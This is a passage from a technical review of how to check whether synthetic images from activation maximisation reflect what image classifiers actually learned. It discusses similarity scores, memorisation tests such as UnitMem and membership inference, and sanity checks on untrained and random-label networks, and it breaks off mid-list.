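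This control is weaker than it looks because each new baseline compares photographs only with others from the same collection. These photographs share whatever is peculiar to that collection, so the baseline could stay high even if the collection differed greatly from ImageNet. Comparing ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same class would show directly how much a change of source reduces similarity.

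Another problem is that the correlation gives every unit the same weight. Photographs of bobsleds usually also contain ice, helmets and spectators, and many units respond to these. An accurate synthetic image of the sled alone would leave those units inactive and so receive a lower similarity score. A low score therefore shows that the network as a whole processes the image unusually, but the pattern in the image may still play a part in how the network classifies photographs. The experiment also covers only one network and one way of making images, and Geirhos and colleagues say that results might differ for other networks.

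They call the check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a synthetic image, and compare it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot rule out an illness that only a blood test would find. The synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass even though the unit it was made for responds only to the grass, because the photographs of cows in that dataset also show grass.

### Synthetic images that score higher than photographs

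Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, argue that a better search removes the mismatch. They call their synthetic images prototypes, which they define as images that maximise a class logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for natural images.

Their search starts from random noise and adjusts pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients. A preliminary stage changes the noise until the network assigns all classes about the same probability, by minimising what they call the probability variance loss. The main stage minimises two losses. One is the negative of the target logit, so minimising it raises the logit. The other penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step the program randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the image. The search runs for 512 steps.

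They tested prototypes for 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes on Inception-V1 and on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For each class, they averaged each unit's activation over 100 natural images and used this class mean as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation of the reference with the prototype, with individual images of the class, and with 100 images from other classes. The table shows these correlations averaged over all layers, with the results of applying the normalisation formula to the averages in the bottom row.

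| Compared with the class mean | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Natural images, same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Natural images, different class | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |
| Prototype, normalised | 1.44 | 1.60 |

On average, then, a prototype was closer to its class than a real photograph of that class was. The normalised figures are rough because the gap between the baselines is only 0.09 or 0.10. For ResNet-18, rounding alone means the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6.

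The advantage also varied by layer. Tagade and Rumbelow's stated criterion is that a prototype must be at least as close to the class mean as every natural image of the class. They report that this held in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of Inception-V1. Averaged over the 11 classes, prototypes were closer than natural images in every layer of ResNet-18. The raw values for the different kinds of image were similar through most of both networks and separated widely only towards the end.

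Rank correlation ignores the size of activations, so the study also used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between activations. By this measure, prototypes were closer to the class mean than natural images were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 (82%) and in 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1 (67%).

They also give scores for three images made with a public implementation of the method from *Feature Visualization*, on ResNet-18:

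| Class | Prototype | Method from *Feature Visualization* |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three images in the right-hand column scored below 0.41, the average for photographs of a different class. On these examples, which come from a different network, the older method does at least as badly as it did for Geirhos and colleagues. How a researcher makes the image therefore matters a great deal, and a failed check may result more from the search than from the network.

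### Why a higher score need not mean a more faithful image

Tagade and Rumbelow chose the random transformations for their prototypes using the same kind of path similarity score that they later report. They tried 125 combinations of rescaling, rotation and shift on ResNet-18, generated a goldfish prototype with each, and kept the combination whose prototype produced activations most similar to the average for 100 goldfish photographs from the training set.

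The settings evidently produce high similarity in general. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and Inception-V1 played no part in the choice of settings. The five best combinations also scored almost the same, between 0.560 and 0.564, so choosing the top one made little difference. But because the settings were selected for high similarity, a high score is to be expected and is not independent evidence that the images are faithful. Since the reference consisted of training images, the selection would also have favoured any memorised detail that these images had in common.

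Another difference is that Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images with one another, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with a class mean. A constructed example shows how this affects the results, and how an image can score higher than photographs of its own class.

Suppose that each unit's activation for a photograph is the sum of a signal, which all photographs of the class share, and independent noise. Here noise means everything peculiar to one photograph, such as its background, lighting and the pose of the object. Across the units of a layer, the signal has variance 1. The noise has variance 1 in each photograph but only 0.5 in the synthetic image, which has no accidental background. The mean of 100 photographs keeps the whole signal, while its noise variance falls to 0.01. For ordinary correlation, which rank correlation follows closely here, the results are:

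- photograph with class mean: 1/√(2 × 1.01) ≈ 0.70
- synthetic image with class mean: 1/√(1.5 × 1.01) ≈ 0.81
- photograph with another photograph: 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50
- synthetic image with a photograph: 1/√(1.5 × 2) ≈ 0.58

The synthetic image scores higher than a photograph only because it has less noise, and it contains no more of the signal. If each photograph is one of the 100 in the mean, its correlation rises slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71, which does not affect this conclusion.

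Using a class mean as the reference, instead of individual photographs, raises all the raw similarities by about the same factor. If different classes have nothing in common (S_different = 0), the synthetic image's normalised similarity is about 1.15 with either reference. The choice of reference is therefore unlikely to explain why the two teams reached opposite results. Testing against individual photographs would also not remove the advantage of a less noisy image.

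The L1 distance has the same weakness. If the noise is normally distributed, the average difference from the class mean is about 0.80 per unit for a photograph and 0.57 for the synthetic image. In a layer with many thousands of independently varying units, practically every photograph would lie close to 0.80. An image at 0.57 would be unlike any of the photographs because it would be closer to the centre of the class than all of them.

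*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* raises a related objection to activation maximisation in general, which is that the most favourable image can be very unlike typical ones. For instance, if an image is 268,203 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image is all zeros. But in almost any random sample, the squares of the numbers add up to about 268,000 rather than 0.

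The winning transformations, which included rotation by up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image's width, may have contributed to such an effect in the prototypes. A search under these conditions favours images that spread the features of a class over the whole picture. A class mean is spread out in a similar way, because the object sits in a different place in each photograph. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to scramble the positions within each channel before computing the correlation.

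Memorised content does not change the calculation. Suppose 0.3 of the signal variance came from units that respond to details of a group of near-identical training photographs, and these details help the network classify only those photographs. The correlations would still be 0.70 and 0.81, as long as the class mean and the synthetic image both contained this part of the signal.

Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to give useful insights for every network and does not address networks altered like the one with the feather unit. They used prototypes of an academic gown and a mortarboard to predict errors on new photographs, which is better evidence about generalisation than any similarity score.

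### Methods that build the matching in

Other researchers have built resemblance to natural images into the search. This produces clearer pictures, but it also makes a good score in the layer-by-layer check easier to get and less informative.

Fel and colleagues call their natural-spectrum constraint MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation). They evaluated it with 500 synthetic images on each of three networks. Their plausibility score is similar to path similarity because it measures how far a synthetic image lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers, so lower scores are better.

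| Network | Fourier method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,248 |

Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 97% of the MACO images and 20 to 64% of the Fourier images, depending on the classifier and the network that the image came from. In a study with 174 participants, people who saw MACO images were better than those who saw Fourier images at predicting which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more strongly. Seeing Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

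The constraint guarantees a natural spectrum but not natural activations in deeper layers. When Fel and colleagues tested MACO's components on FlexiViT, the constraint alone gave a distance of 707, compared with 736 for the Fourier method without random transformations. Adding noise and random crops to MACO reduced the distance to 618, and a mask that hides unimportant parts of the image reduced it further to 572. Most of the improvement came from these additions. The images closest to photographs did not have the highest logits.

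*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further by matching the activations of real photographs instead of maximising activation. For a class, the program records each channel's activations in several layers for 50 random training photographs. It sorts each channel's activations by size and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its sorted lists match these averages. If a channel is strongly active in a tenth of each photograph, it should be strongly active in a tenth of the synthetic image too, but not necessarily in the same place. This discourages the repetition of one motif that is common in synthetic images. The table compares class images for a ResNet-50.

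| Images | ResNet-50 predicts the intended class | FID | CLIP predicts the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Correctly classified photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class logit while matching statistics of the network's features. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the activations for a set of synthetic images differ as a group from those for natural images, so lower values mean closer agreement. CLIP is a separate network that links images with written descriptions. In a study, 58 participants also gave VITAL's images higher ratings and described them in words closer to the correct class.

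The searches for the Fourier and MACO images maximised the target logit, but another class usually had a higher logit, so their accuracy in the second column is low. This is a good reason to record all the logits.

The FID figures are the least surprising result for VITAL, because they come from the second-to-last layer of the same ResNet-50 whose activations VITAL had matched. Görgün and colleagues concede that this measure is in line with their objective. Path similarity would benefit in the same way. If one channel is typically near 5 and another near 0.1, matching both distributions puts most of the units in the right order, even if every activation is at the wrong position in the image. The CLIP result is more independent, but it shows only that the images resemble the class and doesn't establish that the ResNet-50 uses what they depict.

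For class images, VITAL's loss does not include the class logit, so the target affects the image only through the choice of photographs. The image therefore shows features the network detects in photographs of the class, including some that may not affect the class output. Görgün and colleagues describe this problem for hidden units, where grass may appear alongside a bird's beak without contributing to the unit's response. For these units, they multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributes to the target unit, and match these products instead of the raw activations. When they also tried this on class outputs, the image for "agaric", a type of mushroom, concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They see a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and making it faithful to what the network uses.

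Using training photographs as the reference complicates the search for memorisation. If the 50 photographs share an irrelevant detail, the matching can introduce it into the synthetic image whether or not the network relies on it. Görgün and colleagues report that their images for "pineapple" involve units that detect groups of fruit, which many of the training photographs show, and call this a sign of overfitting. If the test photographs also show groups of fruit, the pattern is specific to the dataset rather than memorised. Choosing the reference photographs from held-out images would at least prevent the matching from introducing details that occur only in the training set.

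EnergyDPS, the method proposed in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, draws samples from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the program also pushes the image in the direction that raises the activation of the feature under study. The aim is to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp[β s(x)]

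where p(x) is the probability of image x under the generator, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the push. Among all distributions that reach a given average activation, this one departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researcher thus obtains typical images with a raised activation instead of a single extreme one.

EnergyDPS was tested on DINOv3, a recent vision model. The targets were directions in the model's activations that an auxiliary network had identified as separate features. For 100 random features, images from EnergyDPS and MACO were compared at similar activation levels (16.2 and 16.5). EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. Four people who didn't know which method had produced the images rated how clearly each set conveyed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS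 averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Neither measure shows whether the network processes the images as it processes photographs.

The formula explains why this method is unlikely to produce an off-distribution artefact. In the earlier example, a unit multiplies the contrast of a fine checkerboard by 100. If the generator gives strong checkerboards a probability of zero, q does too, whatever the activation. EnergyDPS would then show ordinary photographs and leave out the unit's strange behaviour. This is useful for learning what the unit does on photographs, but not for finding out whether the artefact exists. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that relying on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

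For methods like these, the check is more informative if the researcher leaves some layers and photographs out of the search. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of a ResNet-50 was enough for good pictures, so the blocks in between could be used for the test. The test photographs should also differ from the reference photographs. Images should be made both with and without the matching, because a unit whose unconstrained image fails badly may still have an artefact that the matching hides.

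### What the score can say about memorisation

The limits of path similarity are clearest for the generalising unit G = 0.9s + 0.1b and the memorising unit M = 0.1s + 0.9b, which share one synthetic image. If both units belong to the same network, that image produces the same activations in every earlier layer. The similarities in those layers are therefore identical for the two units, whichever correlation measure or reference images are used, even though G recognises new bobsleds and M does not.

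A low score is not evidence of memorisation either, because a predictive non-robust pattern, which does help on new photographs, can also produce one. The search may amplify a faint texture far beyond its natural strength and leave out the shapes found in photographs of cats, so most units respond quite differently than they do to those photographs.

Path similarity is therefore evidence about off-distribution artefacts. A low score in the middle layers is a reason to suspect one if images made by other methods also score low. A high score makes one less likely, unless the search optimised for resemblance to natural images. Looking for a memorised pattern requires a comparison that separates training images from held-out images.

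## Comparing activations on training, held-out and synthetic images

A unit that has memorised particular training photographs should respond more strongly to them than to new photographs of the same kind. To check this, a researcher records the unit's activation on training images and on held-out images of the same class, then compares these with its activation on the synthetic image. In the bobsled example, the activation of the memorising unit M drops from 1 on the training photograph to 0.1 on new ones, while that of the generalising unit G drops only to 0.9.

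Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, use differences of this kind for membership inference, which means working out whether a network trained on a given image. They start from the premise that any finite training set contains coincidences. Suppose that all celebrities wear sunglasses in 10% of their photographs, but one happens to wear them in 30% of her training photographs. A network may then learn to treat sunglasses as evidence that a photograph shows her. If half the photographs being tested come from the training set, one that shows her in sunglasses has a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% chance of being a training photograph.

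One coincidence is weak evidence, and a unit that detects sunglasses could show such a difference without having memorised anything. But training favours every feature that happens to predict the training labels, so the coincidences add up in the class output. For independent, normally distributed features with the same variance in both groups, Leino and Fredrikson prove that the best membership test for a class weights each feature by

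(mean in the training set − mean in the population) / variance

They also found that such tests can work on real networks even when training and test accuracy are close. A single unit with many inputs is enough to show how a network can store its training examples and still classify new ones well.

### A linear example

Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers and has the form

x = yμ + ξ

where the label y is +1 or −1. The class signal μ is a fixed vector of length 1. The noise ξ is different for every example and has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each number, which gives it a length of about 10. The unit's weights are the label-weighted average of n training examples:

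w = [y(1)x(1) + … + y(n)x(n)] / n

An example's score is y(w·x), which is positive if the unit classifies it correctly. Held-out examples score 1 on average, because they share only the signal with the weights. For a training example, the weights also contain that example's own noise. The weights are an average over the n training examples, and the noise has a squared length of about 100, so it adds about 100/n to the score. The noise from the other examples is almost at right angles to it and adds nothing on average.

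Activation maximisation finds the input that points in the same direction as w. The length of w is √(1 + 100/n), so if this synthetic input has the same length as a real one, about 10.05, its score is about 10.05 × √(1 + 100/n).

| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, training examples | 11 | 1.1 |
| Average score, held-out examples | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation, held-out examples | 0.33 | 0.10 |
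| Score of the synthetic input | 33 | 10.5 |
| Cosine between synthetic input and signal | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Held-out accuracy | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The synthetic input scores far above any real example in both cases. In standard deviations of the held-out scores, it is about 97 above their mean for n = 10 and about 91 for n = 1,000. The training examples are 30 above that mean for n = 10, but only about one above it for n = 1,000. The synthetic input's score is therefore almost useless for judging how much the unit has memorised.

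The squared cosine gives the share of the synthetic input that comes from the class signal. With ten training examples the share is 9%, and the remaining 91% is noise stored from those examples. With 1,000 examples the shares are reversed. The unit trained on ten examples still classifies 99.9% of new examples correctly, because the noise in the new examples has almost nothing in common with the stored noise. A synthetic image can therefore consist mostly of memorised content even when the network generalises well.

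Feldman's memorisation score would not detect this. A unit trained on nine of the ten examples would classify the tenth correctly about 99.8% of the time, so the score is only about 0.002. The unit has stored the example's noise, but can classify the example correctly without it.

The stored noise makes the unit more fragile. If the signal is spread evenly over the 10,000 numbers, changing each number by about 0.004 cancels the average held-out score for n = 10, compared with 0.01 for n = 1,000. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that, for data and weights of this form, a single training example can be enough to bring the error on new examples below 1% when the noise is moderate. They also show that resisting a change of fixed size in every number takes more examples, and that the number of extra examples grows roughly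 with the square root of the number of inputs.

A similar split between signal and noise can appear in the weights of real networks, which have many layers. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a small network trained by gradient descent. After training, each filter is the sum of its random starting weights, a multiple of the class signal and multiples of the noise in individual training examples. The network does well on both training and test data if the signal part is large and the noise parts are relatively small, but only on the training data if some noise parts are large and every filter has little signal.

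### How to run the comparison

For a trained image classifier, the comparison has eight steps:

1. Choose how to summarise the target unit's response in one number per image, such as the logit for a class output or the average over all positions for a channel.
2. Draw equal numbers of training and held-out images from the same classes.
3. Remove held-out images that are near-duplicates of training images.
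4. Make about ten altered copies of every image in both sets with the random crops, flips and colour changes from training, and average the activation over the copies.
5. Compare the means of the two sets, and also their upper tails, for example the 95th percentile and the maximum.
6. Test whether a difference this large could arise by chance.
7. Correct the result for the number of units tested.
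8. Express the synthetic image's activation in standard deviations from the held-out mean, and report it next to the training images' values.

Using equal numbers of images matters most when comparing maximum activations, because a larger sample tends to contain a more extreme value. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 validation images. If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of 1,000 averages 7.5 and the largest of 50 averages 4.5, even if the unit has memorised nothing. The safest held-out set is one the researcher split off at random before training. With an existing benchmark, an untrained network is a useful check, because any consistent difference in its activations between the sets must come from the images themselves.

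Duplicates across the training and held-out sets hide memorisation, because the network has in effect trained on the held-out copy. Many CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set, and a corrected version, ciFAIR-100, replaces those test images. Becker and colleagues compared the two versions and concluded that duplicates partly explain why suppressing memorisation lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

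The altered copies are needed because the network trained mostly on such copies and may have stored them more strongly than the original photograph. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) found in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* that measurements without altered copies consistently gave lower memorisation values. Altering only one of the two sets would create a difference unrelated to memorisation.

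The upper tails matter because a unit may have memorised very few images. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of bobsleds and only one shows the advertising board. Unit M's activation on that photograph is ten times as large as on any other bobsled, but this raises its average activation by only 0.0009, too little for any test of averages to detect. Similarly, Leino and Fredrikson consider it a more serious privacy violation to identify one training image confidently than to identify all of them with very low confidence.

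A permutation test suits step 6. Thousands of times, the program pools the images, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the difference. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. Alternatively, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distribution curves. In the linear example with n = 1,000, this distance is about 0.37. With 50 images in each group, a distance of about 0.27 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually detect the difference. But one unusual image among 50 moves a curve by only 0.02, so this test is poor at finding rare cases.

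Neither test can show that a unit has memorised a single image. If a training image produces the highest activation, a random division would still put that image in the training group half the time, so the p-value for the maximum is about 0.5. Looking at many units together helps. In a layer of 512 channels without memorisation, the most activating image should be a training image for about 256 channels, and a much larger number would suggest memorisation. Each random division should then be applied to all channels, because channels often respond to the same images.

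Another way to test single images is to compare a unit's activation on the same input before and after memorisation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) does this for a language model trained on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108. After 1,000 training steps the model still gave the correct answers to these sums, but by the end of training it had memorised the wrong ones. The paper shows how a neuron's activation on one sum changed between these two points, compared with its activations on 200,000 sums not in the training data. Researchers can do the same with images if they have saved copies of the network from early in training.

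Testing 512 channels at the 5% level produces about 26 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 512, which lowers it to about 0.0001 and requires more than 10,000 random divisions per channel. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the channels reported.

With thousands of images, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant, so it is sensible to require a minimum effect size as well. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) tests a related question, whether held-out images that show a given concept activate a neuron more than other images do, and accepts a result only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect size is at least 0.33. For memorisation, an easily understood measure of effect size is how often a random training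 image activates the unit more than a random held-out image does. In the linear example, this happens almost always for n = 10 and about 75% of the time for n = 1,000.

### Measuring memorisation in single units

Wang and colleagues developed a score called UnitMem for individual neurons and channels. They designed it for encoders that learn by self-supervision, which means from images without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. For each training image, the program averages the unit's activation over ten altered copies. The score is

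UnitMem = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the highest of these averages and r is the mean over all the other training images. It is 0 if all images activate the unit equally and 1 if only one image activates it at all. A score of 0.5 means that the top image produces three times the average activation of the others, and 0.8 means nine times.

The score is adapted from class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one class on test images. To check that the score responds to memorisation, Wang and colleagues trained one layer of a ResNet-18 further on a single image and followed two of its channels. One channel's score rose from 0.754 to 0.826 after 1,000 passes over the image, which means its activation on the top image went from about 7 times its average on the others to about 10.5 times. The other channel had been inactive and reached only 0.011.

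Their main results come from several architectures and datasets:

- Units with high scores occurred in every part of the encoders, including the first layer, although the average was higher in deeper layers.
- Atypical images produced higher scores. In the last layer of a ResNet-9, the average was 0.52 when they measured it on the most memorised images and 0.25 on the least memorised ones.
- In the later layers of a network trained with labels, most units were more selective for a class than for a single image. In self-supervised encoders, most units were more selective for a single image throughout.
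- Training with differential privacy, which limits and blurs the influence of each training image, lowered the average score, but some units still had high ones.

The third result is the most relevant to synthetic images for class outputs. It suggests that selectivity for single images is less common near the output of an ordinary classifier than in a self-supervised encoder, and that earlier layers are a better place to look for it. A class output could still have memorised a large group of training images.

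A high score is also hard to interpret on its own, because the formula uses only training images. A unit whose activations follow the same exponential distribution on training and held-out images would respond to both in the same way. Among 5,000 images, its largest activation would be on average about 9.1 times the mean, which gives a UnitMem of about 0.80. A unit that detects bobsleds would also score highly if only one training image in the sample showed a bobsled.

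Wang and colleagues address part of this concern with photographs of trucks, planes and cars, nearly all of which show wheels. A unit that detected only wheels would respond to nearly all of them and get a low score, but some units still scored highly. Wheels therefore can't explain these units' scores, but the explanation could be a rarer feature that also occurs in new photographs.

The opposite error is also possible. In the linear example with n = 10, every training example of a class scores about 11, so none stands out and UnitMem for the class is only about 0.02, even though the unit has stored all of them. A simple remedy for both errors is to calculate m and r, the two parts of the formula, for equal numbers of training and held-out images. The exponential unit would then give similar values for both sets, while the linear unit would give about 11 for training images and 1 for held-out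 images.

The formula also requires non-negative activations. If the top image gives 2 and the others average −1, the score is 3, outside the intended range. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) therefore uses absolute values for image generators whose units can have negative activations. Class logits can also be negative, so comparing the two distributions directly is better for class outputs.

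Wang and colleagues also removed units from a ResNet-9 encoder and measured how well a simple classifier could still use its output. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing 10% of the units in each layer.

| Units removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.4% |
| Highest UnitMem | 53.0% |
| Random | 58.1 ± 1.8% |
| Lowest UnitMem | 62.6% |

The units with the highest UnitMem scores were the most useful for classification. Wang and colleagues expected this because earlier work had found that memorisation helps self-supervised encoders on later tasks. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that UnitMem picks out selective units, many of which respond to patterns that recur in new images. Under either explanation, a high score does not show a memorised pattern in the narrow sense.

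*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that, in classifiers trained with labels, a few neurons contribute more than the rest to memorising minority examples (those that do not fit a misleading pattern in the training data). The experiments added random noise to the one, two or three neurons that ranked highest by gradient or magnitude, and measured how accuracy changed in each group of examples. These neurons are reasonable targets for activation maximisation when the aim is to find memorised content.

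### Random labels as a probe for a whole layer

A network may also spread what it has stored over many units, so that no single unit shows a clear difference. Becker and colleagues' random-label prediction heads, small extra output layers that predict arbitrary labels, take input from all the units in a layer together. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, Becker and Risse (2024) tested an earlier version on CIFAR-100, giving each image one of ten random labels. Linear layers, one for each class, eventually predicted nearly all of these labels from the features of a network trained only on the correct labels. The linear layers' accuracy continued to rise after the network's own training accuracy had come close to 100%.

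The extra layer's accuracy of about 70% on ImageNet is far above chance, because with 100,000 random labels, guessing would succeed only 0.001% of the time. About 13 images shared each label. Becker and colleagues added several controls:

- They froze the network at different stages and trained a new extra layer from scratch. On the untrained network it could not learn the labels.
- They attached extra layers at different depths. Accuracy was close to zero after the first block of the transformer and high in the later ones.
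- They calculated how often the extra layer predicted each CIFAR-100 image's label across 50 networks. Repeating the measurement gave similar values for the same images, with a correlation of about 0.9.

So the ability to predict random labels develops during training and varies consistently between images. It is less certain that this ability is memorisation. The extra layer for ImageNet receives 768 features and has 100,000 outputs, which gives it 76.8 million weights to learn labels for 1.28 million images. Those weights alone are not enough, because the layer fails on the untrained network. But training also teaches a network to distinguish images in general, including new ones.

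The obvious control would be to give random labels to held-out images and train an extra layer of the same kind on equal numbers of training and held-out images. If the layer did equally well on both, the features would be detailed but would not show which images the network had seen. Becker and colleagues do not report such a control. They found almost no correlation (0.08) between an image's random-label accuracy and its Feldman score. They explain that Feldman's score partly measures whether a network can generalise to an image from the others, whereas an image's random label cannot be predicted from other images.

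*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a score that applies to both training and unseen images and needs only one trained network. Like random-label accuracy, the score describes images rather than units. It could help a researcher choose which training images to inspect when a unit's strongest activations look suspicious.

Becker and colleagues also ran a membership test on the ImageNet network, which is closer to the comparison of activations. A small classifier used the network's logits, sorted by size, to predict whether an image came from the training set. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the linear example with n = 1,000, the best threshold on the score would be right about 68% of the time, so the two groups overlap to a similar extent. The network classified roughly 93% of training images and 67%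 of test images correctly, so guessing that every correctly classified image is a training image would have been right about 63% of the time. The network's logits therefore differ between seen and unseen images, but too little to identify most training images individually.

Synthesising an image can make such differences larger. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes a method that starts from a photograph that may have been in the training set and synthesises an image to match the network's internal activations for it. Using these synthesised images, a membership test can more easily separate training photographs from new ones. The method needs the original photograph, so the result doesn't show that ordinary activation maximisation recovers memorised content without one.

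### From a gap to a pattern

A difference between training and held-out activations is evidence that the unit's response depends on which images the network trained on. It does not show what caused the difference, which could be an advertising board, the grain of certain photographs or thousands of small coincidences like those in the linear example. The difference may also come from earlier layers, with nothing stored in the unit itself.

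In one example, Leino and Fredrikson examined a face-recognition network whose training images included a photograph of Tony Blair with an unusual pink background. They calculated which parts of each photograph contributed most to the network's answer. His face contributed most in three test photographs, but the background contributed most in the training photograph. The network identified him correctly in all four, so its predictions alone would not have revealed that it had memorised the background.

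A researcher who already suspects a particular pattern can test for it more directly. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) describes a test for a feature that appears in only one training image. The test uses three versions of images from outside the training set: unchanged, with the unique feature added, and with a random feature added instead. If the network responds more strongly to the unique feature than to the random one, it has probably memorised the unique feature, because it could have learned that feature only from the one training image.

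A gap between training and held-out activations also doesn't show that the synthetic image contains the memorised pattern. For example, a unit's activation might be 10 for any clear picture of a bobsled, plus 2 if the picture has the fine grain of a training photograph. Training images would then average 12 and held-out images 10, a large and consistent difference. A search that blurs the image at every step removes the grain, so the synthetic image shows only a bobsled. Without the blurring, the grain might dominate the image and look like static, but a predictive non-robust pattern would also look like static.

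Similar activations on training and test photographs are just as easy to misread. A dataset-specific pattern, such as the green background behind the frogs, activates a unit about equally on both, so the two distributions would match even if the synthetic image showed only that pattern.

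## Checking the comparisons on networks known to have memorised

Most of the comparisons described so far used networks whose memorised content was unknown, so researchers could not tell whether a test gave the right answer. They can check a test by running it on networks that differ in a known way in how much they have memorised.

### Three networks of the same design

The check needs at least three networks with the same architecture:

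- an untrained network, which still has its random starting weights
- a random-label network, which could fit its training labels only by memorising
- a normally trained network.

A score for memorisation should be highest for the random-label network and lowest for the untrained one. The normally trained network should fall in between, since Becker and colleagues could read about 70% of arbitrary labels from the features of such a network. A score for features that generalise should be high for the normally trained network and low for the other two.

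*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that a network's answer depends on. The experiments trained networks on permuted labels until they passed 95% training accuracy, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks for the same images. If a method gives the same maps for both, it cannot explain anything that depends on the relationship between images and labels.

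The untrained network shows how much of a result comes from the architecture alone. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) synthesised convincing textures with an untrained network. According to its discussion, a visualisation that works equally well without training is evidence about the architecture.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a more gradual version of this control. The method changes a photograph to raise a chosen logit, in this case to make a picture of a junco, a small bird, look more like one of several classes. As more layers received random weights, starting from the output, the photograph changed towards seemingly random targets, and finally stopped changing. The penalty's strength was fixed, and the penalty came to dominate in the randomised networks. An image that hardly changes may therefore mean only that the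 penalty was too strong for that network, which is another reason to try several strengths.

Networks trained on random labels also learn something about images, so they are an imperfect control. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019), a network trained on shuffled labels still treated fragments of an outline somewhat like the complete shape, though the effect was weaker than with true labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* examined the first-layer filters of 70 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Together, the filters reflected the statistics of small image patches, but this was not obvious from any single filter.

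Data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of each image, makes the problem much worse. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They classified each test image by the true classes of the 20 training images with the most similar features.

| Training | Accuracy on test images |
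|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% |

All four trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly. Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features worse than those of an untrained network. With augmentation, the features were almost as good as those learned from true labels, and only the last layers fitted the random labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues explain that the network lacks the capacity to memorise every altered copy separately, so it has to learn what the copies of an image have in common. A random-label network trained with augmentation therefore contains many features that generalise. Comparing a random-label network trained without augmentation with a normal network trained with it is also unfair,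 because the two differ in both labels and augmentation. The simplest solution is to train both without augmentation.

Testing more networks also makes it less likely that a score passes by chance. A score unrelated to memorisation would put three networks in the expected order one time in six. With ten random-label and ten normally trained networks, it would rank every random-label network above every normal one once in 184,756 times.

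### Significant paths through a network

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, applied all three controls to InceptionV3, the ImageNet network on which Zhang and colleagues had shown that random labels can be fitted. Instead of looking at activations alone, they looked at how activations combine with the weights:

1. For each connection into a unit, multiply the connection's weight by the activation that arrives through it.
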